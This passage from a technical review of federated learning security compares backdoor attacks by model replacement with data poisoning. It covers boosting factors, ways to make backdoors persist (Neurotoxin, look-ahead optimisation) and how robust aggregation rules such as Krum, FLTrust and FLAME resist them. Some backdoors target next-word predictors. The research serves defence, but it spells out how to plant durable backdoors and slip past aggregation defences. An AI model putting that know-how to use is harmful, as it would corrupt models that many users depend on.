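| Malicious training | 6 epochs, initial learning rate 0.05 | 10 epochs, initial learning rate 2 |
| Boosting factor $n/\eta$ | 100 | 100 |

The main experiments tested semantic backdoors. The attacker tried to make the image classifier label certain cars as birds and the word predictor complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word. For the word predictor, the attacker also replaced the end of each training sequence with the trigger sentence and computed the loss only on the last word, whereas honest clients compute it on every word.

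In the data-poisoning baseline, malicious clients trained on poisoned data and submitted the resulting updates without boosting them. If the server selected several malicious clients at once, the model-replacement attacker divided one boosted update among them, while the baseline clients each submitted their own.

In the single-round experiments, the server selected one malicious client once, after five ordinary rounds, and training continued for another 95. The boosted update immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% and left accuracy on the main task unchanged. Backdoor accuracy then declined gradually. Even a poor backdoor, which completed the common phrase "like driving" with the uncommon word "Jeep", worked for more than 20 rounds. Data poisoning failed to plant any backdoor under these conditions. In another test, one boosted update planted ten sentence backdoors at once,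 all with at least 90% accuracy, and lowered main-task accuracy by less than one percentage point.

In the repeated attacks, the attacker controlled a fixed share of all clients and took part whenever the server selected one of them. The paper measured mean backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of all clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. For word prediction, the paper's 2019 revision gives inconsistent figures. According to the introduction, 8 malicious clients out of 80,000 achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while data poisoning needed 400. The results section gives the shares as 0.01% and 2.5%. The first share matches the 8 clients, but 2.5% of 80,000 is 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients, and it is unclear from the paper which is correct.

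The gap is so large because model replacement may need only one selection, while data poisoning needs malicious clients to take part regularly. If the server picks 100 of 80,000 clients each round, eight malicious clients can expect one selection in 100 rounds, while 400 can expect one every two rounds and 2,000 can expect two or three every round. On CIFAR-10, 1% of all clients is one client, which takes part in about one round in ten, while 20% supplies two of the ten updates in a typical round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the data-poisoning baseline gets much weaker as the number of clients per round grows, while model replacement does not. The boosting factor $n/\eta$ depends on the total number of clients in the federation, not on how many take part in a round.

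The comparison behind these ratios is not entirely clean. The baseline attacker was stronger than a pure label flipper because it also chose its own number of epochs and learning rate, but it may have chosen them poorly. A low learning rate suits an attacker who wants to keep $X$ close to the shared model and boost the difference later, but without boosting it only makes the update smaller. Summed over its epochs, the image attacker's learning rate comes to about 0.11, compared with 0.2 for an honest client.

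The server's settings in the image task also favoured boosting. With $n = 100$, $\eta = 1$ and ten clients per round, the server moved the model only a tenth of the way along the average update, so an unboosted client contributed a hundredth of its update rather than a tenth. The same scaling slowed honest clients as they trained the backdoor out, but the attacker offset it by multiplying its update by 100 instead of 10.

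Model replacement also required a lot of data when the backdoor used a pixel-pattern trigger. The attacker had to train on 20,000 ordinary images, compared with the 500 held by an average client in that federation, to keep its model from classifying nearly everything as a bird.

Data poisoning has worked better in later tests of trigger backdoors than it did in 2018, when the pixel-pattern baseline failed completely. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark, an attacker with 10% of all clients stamped a fixed pattern on 20 of every 64 training images and took part whenever the server selected its clients. By the end of a 300-round attack under plain averaging, the success rate was 58% on CIFAR-10 and 65% on handwritten characters. The single-round boosted attack was still more effective, reaching 99% and 88% on the same datasets.

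### When boosting adds little

*Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021), a study of how heterogeneity affects trigger backdoors in handwritten characters, tweets and CIFAR-10 images, seems to contradict all this. When the researchers boosted the malicious clients' contributions by factors of 5 and 10 in a side experiment, attack success rose only slightly and the model's ordinary accuracy fell. They concluded that their findings about unboosted attacks should carry over to model replacement.

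Their standard set-up, in which malicious clients made up 50% of each round, probably explains the result. An attacker who supplies half the updates suffers little dilution. If the server takes a plain average and the malicious clients all submit similar updates, multiplying those updates by 2 is enough to replace the model. Multiplying them by 5 moves the model two and a half times as far as the attacker intended, and multiplying them by 10 moves it five times as far, which would easily account for the lost accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' single-round attack, one client had to overcome a hundredfold dilution. The 2021 result is good evidence that boosting is nearly useless to an attacker who already dominates the round, but it is little evidence about an attacker with one client in a hundred.

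Zawad and colleagues also found a stronger attack that needs no boosting. In their usual attack, a malicious client spread its triggered images evenly over its local training batches. When it put the same number of triggered images into the last five of its ten batches, the backdoor worked much better on handwritten characters, because less local training followed to weaken it. Poisoning only the last batch worked about as well with 80% fewer triggered images. The advantage of poisoning late batches grew with heterogeneity. The client has to control the order of its training examples, which it can't do if the prescribed procedure shuffles them, but it doesn't have to write the update itself. Some effects that researchers credit to update poisoning may therefore need only control of the training procedure.

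### Making a backdoor last

Once the attacker is absent, honest training starts to remove the backdoor, however it was inserted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried to slow this down by lowering the attacker's learning rate. In the image task, backdoor accuracy dropped soon after the attack and then rose again. Their explanation is that a low learning rate finds a backdoored model very close to the current one, but most models near that one lack the backdoor. Honest clients use a higher learning rate, so they move the model away from the backdoored one at first, and later training often leads back to a model with the backdoor.

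The word predictor showed no such dip. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words, make up 94% of its parameters, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. If the trigger contains rare words, honest clients hardly ever change the parameters that store it.

In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) give a general method for making a backdoor last. They consider a backdoor stored in a single parameter. If honest clients also use that parameter, each later round has some chance of undoing the backdoor. With a 5% chance per round, the probability that it survives falls to one half after about 14 rounds, and with a 1% chance, after about 69. Under their method, the attacker therefore stores the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change. There are many such parameters, because a small number of coordinates account for most of the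 length of a typical gradient.

In Neurotoxin, the client uses the shared gradient from the previous round to predict the next one and marks its largest coordinates, for example the top 1%. While training locally on the poisoned data, the client sets its own gradient to zero at the marked coordinates and learns the backdoor with the rest. If it marks too many, too few coordinates remain for learning the backdoor. Neurotoxin adds one line of code to an existing attack. The client must control its training procedure and see the previous round's result, but it doesn't need to be able to write its update freely.

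The main tests used next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients and usually ten per round. One malicious client took part in each attacked round, and the server limited the length of updates throughout. In the paper's description of the algorithm, the baseline attacker only trains on poisoned data, so the tests come close to comparing data poisoning with control of the training procedure. A backdoor's lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack during which it still works more than half the time.

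| Test | Baseline lifespan | Neurotoxin lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 11 | 67 |
| Three-word trigger | 78 | 123 |
| Two-word trigger | 54 | 93 |
| One-word trigger | 32 | 122 |
| 100 clients per round | 56 | 154 |
| Without added noise | 17 | 70 |
| With noise added by the server | 13 | 41 |

The gain was largest for short, common triggers, which honest clients would otherwise overwrite soonest. Noise cut the lifespan of Neurotoxin's backdoor by about 40% and the baseline's by about a quarter. Zhang, Panda and colleagues suggest that Neurotoxin lost more because the server adds noise to every parameter equally, including those that honest clients barely change, where Neurotoxin stores the backdoor.

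Wen and colleagues went further by simulating the honest clients. Their attacker plays through several future rounds, using its own clean data to stand in for other people's, and adjusts its update so that the backdoor still works at the end. If $\theta_i$ is the shared model $i$ rounds ahead, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left[\ell_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta_i) + \ell_{\text{clean}}(\theta_i)\right]$$

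over the model it submits, on which every $\theta_i$ depends. This attack does use control of the update itself, because the attacker optimises the submitted parameters directly instead of deriving them from a dataset. In one experiment with a length limit, the attacker contributed 100 updates at random times during the first 500 rounds, out of 20,000 updates in the whole of training. At the end of training the backdoor worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attack that boosted its update to the limit without looking ahead. In another set of tests, where the attacker took part in every round for a while, the benefit varied by task. Average backdoor accuracy after the first attack rose from 12% to 29% for word prediction, but only from 65% to 67% for images with uneven data.

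Dao and colleagues (2025) give two reasons to discount the Neurotoxin results somewhat. They note that Neurotoxin's tests measured the backdoor on the same poisoned data the attacker had trained on, so the reported lifespans are weak evidence of how long it would work on new inputs. They also found that Neurotoxin's advantage depends on whether the malicious clients share a dataset. When each malicious client had its own data, the clients marked different coordinates, and their combined update spread into parameters that honest clients do use. The same problem affected Chameleon, another method for making backdoors last, which works on the model's internal features. An attacker who controls the clients' software could copy one dataset to all of them, but the original comparison took this extra step for granted.

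A lower server learning rate made the backdoor slower to take hold and slower to fade in Dao and colleagues' tests with a fixed-pattern trigger. The image experiments of 2018 effectively used a low rate of 0.1, which probably explains some of the durability seen there.

Attackers who only poison data can also create durable backdoors. In the same benchmark, backdoors with a fixed pattern lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, but only 48 on handwritten characters. The IBA attack, which trains a small network to generate its triggers, lasted for all of the roughly 300 rounds that Dao and colleagues observed on both datasets. IBA's malicious clients need the shared model and have to coordinate their triggers, but they can submit the updates produced by ordinary training on the poisoned images.

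## Can poisoned data reproduce any malicious update?

If a client could always find a dataset that produced the update it wanted under the prescribed training, it would gain nothing by writing the update directly. Researchers have studied this mainly for a single gradient step, where the update is the gradient multiplied by the negative learning rate, so the question is which gradients a client can produce by choosing its data.

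### Reachable gradients

A client's gradient is the average of its examples' gradients. How far the client can steer that average depends on which parts of its data it can choose.

| The client chooses | Gradients it can reach |
|---|---|
| The gradient itself | Every vector with as many entries as the model has parameters |
| Any data | Averages over any features, however extreme, with any labels |
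| Feasible data | Averages over inputs in the valid format, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255 |
| Labels of fixed examples | Averages over the client's own examples with any labels |

Each set contains the next, and the last, reached by changing labels alone, is finite, since a client with 500 images and ten classes has at most $10^{500}$ ways to label them. For neural networks, *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) gives a rough reason to expect a large gap between the updates a client can send directly and those it can produce with poisoned data. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 adjustable values, while the small network attacked in the paper has 1.6 million parameters. However, a client can combine many images, so this comparison doesn't prove that the gap is large.

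Some gradients cannot be produced by any dataset. A simple example is a model with one parameter $\theta$ and the loss $z\theta$, where every data point $z$ must lie between −1 and 1. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss in its proofs. The gradient of each example is $z$, so the average gradient of any dataset also lies between −1 and 1, but a client that writes its own update can submit a gradient of 10.

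Removing the limit on the data doesn't always help. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, show this for logistic regression with two classes. Let $\tilde{x}$ be an example's features multiplied by its label, +1 or −1, and let $t = w \cdot \tilde{x}$, which is positive when the model $w$ classifies the example correctly. The gradient is $g = -\tilde{x}/(1+e^t)$, and therefore

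$$w \cdot g = \frac{-t}{1+e^t} \ge -0.278$$

An example that the model gets badly wrong pushes the weights back towards zero, and this push has no upper limit. An example that it gets right pushes the weights further out, but this push peaks at $t \approx 1.28$ and then fades as the model becomes more confident. If the model has a single weight, equal to 1, a data poisoner can produce a gradient of +5 with $\tilde{x} \approx -5$, but no data can produce a gradient of −5. Poisoned data can raise the weight by at most 0.278 times the learning rate in one step.

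In linear regression, data poisoning can reproduce every update if the system accepts features and answers of any size. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$, the gradient is $(w \cdot x - y)\,x$. To obtain any gradient $g$, the client makes up one example with features $x = g$ and answer $y = w \cdot g - 1$.

Lu and colleagues also work out how much poisoned data an attacker needs for training to end at a chosen model $w$. At that model, the gradient of the poisoned data has to cancel the gradient of the clean data. For logistic regression, if the clean gradient $g_{\text{clean}}$ satisfies $w \cdot g_{\text{clean}} = c > 0$, the attacker needs at least $c/0.278$ poisoned examples per clean one. For $c = 0.0278$, that is one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. For linear regression, any amount of poisoned data is enough.

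The researchers wanted to lower the general accuracy of a centrally trained model, and they started from the difference between poisoning its data and changing its parameters directly. On MNIST, an existing attack that added 3% poisoned data changed a convolutional network's parameter vector by 74% of its length but lowered accuracy by only 1.1 percentage points. Changing the parameters directly by 50% lowered accuracy by 24.8 points. The direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size, although a better data attack might have closed some of the gap.

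### The 2022 equivalence theorem

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proved that in one kind of federated learning, a data poisoner can steer the shared model to the same final states as an attacker who submits gradients directly. The theorem is about the model at the end of training, so the poisoned data don't have to reproduce each individual update.

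The setting is personalised federated learning, in which every client $n$ keeps its own model $\theta_n$ and a shared model $\rho$ links them. The system minimises

$$\sum_n \left[ L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2 \right]$$

where $L_n$ is the client's loss on its data $D_n$ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the models pull on one another. Each client reports the gradient of the second term with respect to $\rho$, which is $2\lambda(\rho - \theta_n)$. Its data therefore influence the report only through its local model. If the client can make its local model anything it likes, it can make the report any vector it likes.

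The theorem assumes that the local losses are convex (bowl-shaped), that the learning rate is constant, and that the system satisfies local PAC* learning. This property means that a client can, with high probability, bring its local model as close as it wants to a preferred model by labeling enough data with that model, whatever data the other clients hold. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression have this property. Under these assumptions, a single malicious client can bring the shared model to a target $\theta^{\text{tar}}$ with gradients that settle to a fixed vector if and only if some dataset brings the shared model arbitrarily close to the same target.

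To construct the dataset, the attacker works backwards from the target.

1. It finds the gradient $g^\infty$ that it would have to keep sending to hold the shared model at $\theta^{\text{tar}}$. This is minus the sum of the honest clients' gradients there.
2. It finds the local model that would report this gradient. Solving $2\lambda(\theta^{\text{tar}} - \theta^{\text{atk}}) = g^\infty$ gives $\theta^{\text{atk}} = \theta^{\text{tar}} - g^\infty/2\lambda$.
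3. It draws many random inputs and labels them with $\theta^{\text{atk}}$. Prescribed training on this dataset then leads its local model to $\theta^{\text{atk}}$.

Suppose the model has one parameter, $\lambda$ is set to 1, and ten honest clients have local models that stay at 0. The attacker wants the shared model to be 1. At that value the honest gradients add up to $10 \times 2 \times (1 - 0) = 20$, so the attacker has to report a gradient of −20, which requires a local model of 11. The shared model is then the average of ten zeros and 11, which is 1. By labelling its data with a more extreme model than the one it wants, the attacker has in effect boosted its contribution elevenfold. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the amount of poisoned data has to grow in proportion to the number of other clients.

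The construction in step 3 chooses only labels, but it needs an unlimited supply of inputs that vary in every direction. A phone with a fixed set of photographs doesn't have that, so the construction doesn't show that label flipping is as powerful as other attacks for such a client.

In their main experiment, ten honest clients held 6,000 MNIST images each, and one malicious client tried to make the shared model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on, which would reduce its accuracy to zero. They first built a gradient attack that resembles model replacement but also estimates the honest clients' contribution from the previous round and subtracts it, then converted this attack into poisoned data. The shared model adopted the shifted labels with 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones.

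The attacker needed so few images because it generated points to which $\theta^{\text{atk}}$ assigns about equal probability across all ten digits. Such points carry the most information about the boundaries between classes. Many of the images had pixel values outside the valid range. When restricted to valid images, the attack needed about 100,000 of them against only two honest clients. Because convergence was slow, the researchers also started training near the model they expected it to reach.

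The theorem doesn't extend to whole neural networks, because many parameter settings compute the same function, so there is no single "preferred model" to recover. For CIFAR-10, Farhadkhani and colleagues attacked only the last layer of a pretrained network and submitted feature vectors instead of images, which they acknowledge is not quite data poisoning. The theorem also doesn't cover an attack that relies on one well-timed update, because it only describes the final result of a long, steady attack. In FedAvg, a client starts each round from the shared model and trains for a few epochs, so it may be unable to reach a distant $\theta^{\text{atk}}$.

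### Equivalence under robust aggregation

Two later results on untargeted attacks address whether the two kinds of attacker remain equally harmful when the server uses a robust aggregation rule.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, compared the worst training loss that each attacker can cause. If $f$ of $n$ clients are malicious, data poisoning can leave an error of order

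$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

where $\zeta^2$ measures heterogeneity and $\mu$ describes the shape of the loss. They then proved that arbitrary updates can't cause an error of a higher order if the server uses a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values, and clients smooth their gradients over time. The advantage of writing the update is therefore at most a constant factor by this measure.

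Boudou and colleagues found a larger difference in generalisation error, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on new data. They analysed a rule that averages the group of $n - f$ gradients with the smallest variance. In an example with the same loss $z\theta$ and 15 clients, five of them malicious, five honest clients send 1 and the other five send −1, so the honest average is 0. If the malicious clients poison their data, the most they can send is 1. The rule then picks the ten identical values and outputs 1. If they write their updates directly, they can send 2. The rule still picks their values, along with the five honest 1s, because that group has a variance of 0.25 and the honest group has a variance of 1. The output is 1.5, which no dataset could have produced.

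The proof also relies on an update poisoner being able to react during training, while a data poisoner in this model must fix its dataset in advance. When at least a third of all clients are malicious, some update attack causes a larger generalisation error than any data poisoning can. The ratio between the two errors is of order 2 at one third and grows roughly with the square root of the number of clients as the malicious fraction approaches one half. There is no such proof below one third, but in a simulation with 15 clients the gap appeared for every number of malicious clients from one to seven.

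### Images built from malicious gradients

Bouaziz and colleagues tested how much the difference shrinks if a data poisoner can react too. At every training step, their attacker reads the model's parameters and makes new poisoned images. It can't see the honest clients' current data, but it has a separate dataset drawn from the same distribution.

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient it wants to send, then adjusts the pixels of its images until their gradient is as close to that one as possible, clipping the pixels to valid values. The technique comes from privacy attacks, in which an eavesdropper reconstructs a client's private images from the gradient they produced. A solution must exist in a privacy attack because real images produced the gradient, but there may be no images that produce a given malicious gradient.

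The attacker tried to imitate three untargeted attacks. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of training, and the orthogonal attack makes the average gradient perpendicular to the honest one so that training stalls. Little Is Enough shifts each coordinate of the average honest gradient by a multiple of its standard deviation, so that the result looks like an unusual but honest gradient.

The best-known result is for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent and plain averaging. When 1% of each batch was valid images built to imitate the Little Is Enough attack, training diverged in three of four runs and the model became useless. Bouaziz and colleagues describe this as the first data poisoning attack to reduce a neural network to random guessing with a minority of poisoned points. At the same 1% share, images that imitated the other two attacks did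 little more than slow training slightly.

Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the gradients before each step, defeated the attack. The table gives the best validation accuracy during training, which was 67.1% without poisoning. Random guessing would achieve 10%.

| Imitated attack | Gradients sent directly, 1% | Poisoned images, 1% | Poisoned images, 10% | Poisoned images, 20% |
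|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 66.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| Orthogonal | 9.9% | 66.4% | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Little Is Enough | 10.2% | 66.3% | 65.7% | 62.1% |

The poisoned images did delay training. With 20% poison imitating Little Is Enough, the model took 22 epochs instead of four to reach its best accuracy. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, took a larger share of poison to damage. The attack weakened further when the poisoned images had to stay very close to real ones.

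The attack had mixed success against Multi-Krum, a robust rule that keeps only gradients close to their neighbours. When set to tolerate 10% malicious gradients, Multi-Krum kept more than 90% of those that imitated Little Is Enough at doses of 1%, 5% and 10%. A 5% dose drastically reduced accuracy, but gradients that passed the filter did not always do damage.

The 1% result shows that data poisoning can be as destructive as update poisoning in at least one realistic network, but the other tests show how much this depends on the circumstances. It also depends on clients taking only one gradient step per round. If clients train for several epochs, an image tailored to the starting model would produce a different gradient after the first local step, so the attacker would have to plan for the whole sequence of steps.

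### The most damaging labels

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi give their label flipper the same knowledge of the model but a limited budget. In each round, it controls a share $k$ of the examples and may change the labels of at most a share $b$ of those, so it flips at most a share $\rho = kb$ of all labels.

The attacker picks a direction $\Delta$ and chooses the labels that minimise $\langle \Delta, g \rangle$, the inner product between that direction and the average gradient. For an untargeted attack, $\Delta$ is the gradient that honest labels would have produced, so a lower inner product means training makes less progress or goes backwards. To move the model towards particular parameters $\theta^{\text{tar}}$, the attacker instead sets $\Delta = \theta^{\text{tar}} - \theta$.

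For softmax regression this problem has an easy exact solution. Because a label enters the gradient only by subtracting the features $x$ from the row of the labelled class, changing an example's label from $a$ to $c$ lowers the objective by

$$\Gamma = (\Delta_c - \Delta_a) \cdot x$$

divided by the number of examples, where $\Delta_c$ is the row of $\Delta$ for class $c$. Consider again the car with features $(1, 2)$ from the worked example of a flipped label, and suppose for simplicity that its honest gradient is the whole of $\Delta$. The products $\Delta_c \cdot x$ are −1.5 for "car", 1.0 for "bird" and 0.5 for "other". Relabelling the car as a bird gains 2.5 and relabelling it as "other" gains 2.0, so the attacker prefers "bird".

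Under plain averaging, the gains from separate flips add up independently. The attacker can therefore find the best new label for each example, rank the examples by gain, and flip those at the top until the budget runs out or the gains stop being positive. No other choice within the budget gives a lower inner product in that round, but this greedy method may not be the best way to reduce accuracy by the end of training. The argument fails for a median, because its output isn't a sum of separate contributions.

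El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with softmax regression and a two-layer network, averaging six runs and giving all clients similar data. The goal was always to lower accuracy. Under plain averaging, the chosen flips generally did more damage than the same number of random flips, and changing 5% of the labels could reduce accuracy or make training unstable. The method also worked on the two-layer network, where the optimality proof doesn't hold.

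The poisoned gradients were on average only 0.04% to 2.8% longer than honest ones, so a limit on length would hardly have affected them. The difference may have been this small partly because the researchers scaled every image to unit length and used a low learning rate. These choices probably kept the models too unsure of their predictions for wrong labels to lengthen the gradients much.

They then replaced averaging with two robust rules, the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean, which limit the effect of extreme values in each coordinate. On both datasets, the greedy flips still lowered the two-layer network's accuracy, doing more damage than random flips and nearly as much as Little Is Enough, an attack in which malicious clients submit gradients directly.

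### How fair is the comparison with Little Is Enough?

That last result would be remarkable if the two attackers had equal resources, but the comparison favours the label flipper in several ways.

For a given $\rho$, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi gave the update poisoner a share $\rho$ of the 100 clients and let the label flipper flip a share $\rho$ of the labels, which can mean control over much more data. If the label flipper controls half the examples and flips a tenth of them, $\rho$ is 5%. The update poisoner then gets five clients, while the label flipper can search through as much data as 50 clients hold. Their experiment with two MNIST digits suggests that this difference matters. For the same $\rho$, flipping a small share of a large pool often did more damage than flipping a large share of a small one, since a larger pool contains more examples worth flipping. A comparison between attackers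 with equal resources would give both the same number of compromised clients.

In the published training procedure, the label flipper also gets access to a new random subset of the data in every round. If that subset is spread across all the clients, each client contributes a few bad labels and none is wholly honest or malicious. The median and the trimmed mean are designed to resist a minority of bad clients, so this problem differs from the one in Little Is Enough.

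Both attackers know a great deal. The label flipper reads the model and the honest gradient in each round, and the update poisoner computes the mean and standard deviation of the honest clients' gradients. But a real client that flips labels often does so once, before training, and may never see the model's parameters. The experiment therefore measures the most that a very well-informed attacker could achieve by flipping labels.

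The experiment also didn't use Little Is Enough at full strength. The malicious clients always shifted each coordinate by three standard deviations, whereas Bouaziz and colleagues adjusted the shift to do the most damage to the rule in use. The trimmed mean removed only the top and bottom 10% of values, but the tests included up to 45% malicious clients. Above 10%, some malicious values could survive the trimming under either attack. The experiment shows that well-chosen labels can do serious damage under these rules, but not that labels are nearly as powerful as arbitrary updates.

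### From accuracy loss to backdoors

The experiments by Farhadkhani, Bouaziz, El-Kabid and their colleagues all measured a general loss of accuracy, and none tested a backdoor. Even the attacker who aimed for a specific model chose one that misread every digit. The closest test of a narrower goal is in *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested class confusion without a trigger. The attacker wanted the model to classify 1s as 7s and still classify other digits correctly.

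Zhu and colleagues' attacker trains a target model on flipped labels, then alters images of 7s, without changing their labels, until their gradient points from the current model towards the target. It matches the gradient's direction but not its length. To gain influence, the attacker adds fake clients that train on these images. In the standard set-up, 20 of the 50 original clients were malicious and each created five fake ones, so there were 100 fake clients and 30 honest ones. Zhu and colleagues report that the method outperformed the attacks they compared it with, but few real attackers could outnumber honest clients by more than three to one.

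In principle, the 2022 theorem carries over to backdoors because the target can be any model, including one with a backdoor, but it holds only for convex losses and the personalised setting it assumes. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's method also accepts a target model, so an attacker could aim it at a backdoored one, but they tested only the untargeted version. The evidence that changing labels alone can plant a trigger backdoor still comes from centralised training.

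For backdoors, data that produce the right update direction are often easy to find. An attacker usually computes a backdoored update by training on triggered or mislabelled examples, so a data poisoner with the same examples can produce that update too. But the poisoner can't multiply the update by 100 before sending it, or easily reproduce an update whose parameters the attacker has optimised directly, as Wen and colleagues did to make a backdoor last. The accuracy experiments mostly test whether data can imitate unusual directions, and they provide much less evidence about whether data can make up for being unable to scale the update.

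## Which malicious updates do robust aggregation rules stop?

Model replacement works because plain averaging gives longer updates more influence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no choice of fixed, non-zero weights prevents such an attack. ("Byzantine" describes participants that may send anything.) A robust aggregation rule therefore has to treat updates according to their contents. Shejwalkar and colleagues sort the common rules by whether they rescale updates, filter the values of individual parameters or filter whole updates.

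Write $n$ for the number of clients in a round and $f$ for the number of malicious ones among them.

### Clipping, median and trimmed mean

In norm clipping, the server sets a limit $M$ on the length (norm) of an update. It shortens any longer update to $M$ without changing its direction, then averages as usual:

$$\Delta_k^{\text{clipped}} = \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}$$

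Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit, without changing its direction. It doesn't require knowing $f$, but the limit has to suit the lengths of honest updates. In the handwriting experiments of Sun and colleagues, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2 in most rounds, so a limit of 3 would leave nearly all of them unchanged. Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the limit. Such an attacker would never send an overlong update, so rejecting overlong updates would be no better than shortening them.

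Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both rules treat each parameter separately. For the median, the server takes the middle of the $n$ values that clients submitted for a parameter, or the mean of the middle two if $n$ is even. For the trimmed mean, it sorts the values, removes a fraction $\beta$ of them from each end, and averages the rest.

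The median needs an honest majority. The trimmed mean also needs a $\beta$ at least as large as the malicious fraction in the round, so the server has to guess how many attackers there are. Both rules filter each parameter separately, so a client whose value is discarded for one parameter may still influence another. The proofs assume that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true in federated learning.

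### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's whole update. An obvious way to choose would be to take the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding clients can defeat this. One sends an absurdly distant vector, which drags the average of all updates far away. The other submits that average, which minimises the total by definition. Krum avoids the problem by ignoring distant updates when it scores each candidate:

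1. The server measures the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update, it adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest distances to other updates. The sum is the update's score.
3. It adopts the update with the lowest score and discards the other $n - 1$.

The server must know $f$ or an upper limit on it, and $n$ must exceed $2f + 2$. The proof assumes that honest clients draw independent samples from the same distribution and that their gradients are accurate. With ten clients, one of them malicious, the true gradient must be at least 4.8 times as long as the typical distance between it and an honest client's gradient. This condition tends to fail eventually as training proceeds, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero near a minimum while the differences between clients' samples remain.

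Discarding all but one update lowers accuracy when clients' data differ. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data split among 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report an ordinary accuracy of 46.9% for Krum, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

Multi-Krum, which reached 86.2%, averages several low-scoring updates. In the original version, the server picks an update with Krum, removes it from the list and repeats. In a simpler version, it scores all the updates once and averages the $m$ best. Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the simpler version was robust, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, proved that it is. They measure a rule by its worst possible ratio of squared error to honest variance:

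$$\kappa^* = \sup \frac{\lVert F - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

Here $F$ is the rule's output, $S$ is the set of honest updates and $\bar{x}_S$ is their average. A smaller $\kappa^*$ is better, but no rule can go below $f/(n-2f)$, so an attacker always keeps some influence. With ten clients, one of them malicious, this minimum is 0.125. By the paper's formulas, $\kappa^*$ is then between 0.5 and 2.6 for Multi-Krum when it keeps nine updates, and between 0.8 and 6.6 for Krum.

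The lower figure for Multi-Krum comes from a case you can check by hand. Eight honest clients send 0, one honest client sends −1 and the malicious client sends 0.999. Multi-Krum drops the −1 because it is slightly further from the rest, and averages the other nine values to 0.111. The honest average is −0.111. Plain averaging gives almost exactly 0, which is half as far from the honest average as Multi-Krum's result. A malicious update can therefore take the place of an honest one by being slightly less unusual. This matters for backdoors because the most unusual honest client may be the one whose data contradict the backdoor.

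### FLTrust and FLAME

The rules so far rely on clients' updates alone. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server some data of its own, a small "root" dataset that it has collected and checked. About 100 examples may be enough. In each round the server trains the shared model on this dataset, just as a client would, and obtains its own update $g_0$. It then processes each client's update as follows:

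1. It computes the cosine similarity between the client's update and $g_0$, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.
2. It uses this number as the client's trust score, replacing negative scores with 0.
3. It rescales the update to the length of $g_0$.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

FLTrust discards every update at a right angle or more to the server's own and rescales the rest to the length of the server's update. It doesn't require an honest majority. Cao and colleagues prove that the shared model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of malicious clients, provided that the loss is strongly convex, each client takes a single training step per round, and the root data come from the same distribution as the clients' data. The loss of a neural network isn't strongly convex.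 In practice, the method depends on root data that are clean and reasonably representative.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, designed their rule specifically against backdoors. It combines several defences:

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of local models and runs a clustering algorithm that accepts a cluster only if it contains more than half of the models. It discards every model outside that cluster.
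2. It finds the median length $S_t$ of all the updates, including those it has just rejected, and clips the remaining updates to that length.
3. It averages them with equal weights.
4. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\lambda S_t$ to every parameter.

FLAME assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious but makes no formal assumption about how their data are distributed. Because most clients are honest, the clipping limit stays within the range of honest update lengths, and it falls as those updates get shorter during training. The clustering removes only models that deviate sharply in direction. Nguyen and colleagues accept that an attacker can make other backdoored models arbitrarily hard to distinguish from honest ones, and rely on noise to counter them.

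They set the amount of noise with a formula from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much individual training examples can affect a model:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2 \ln \frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

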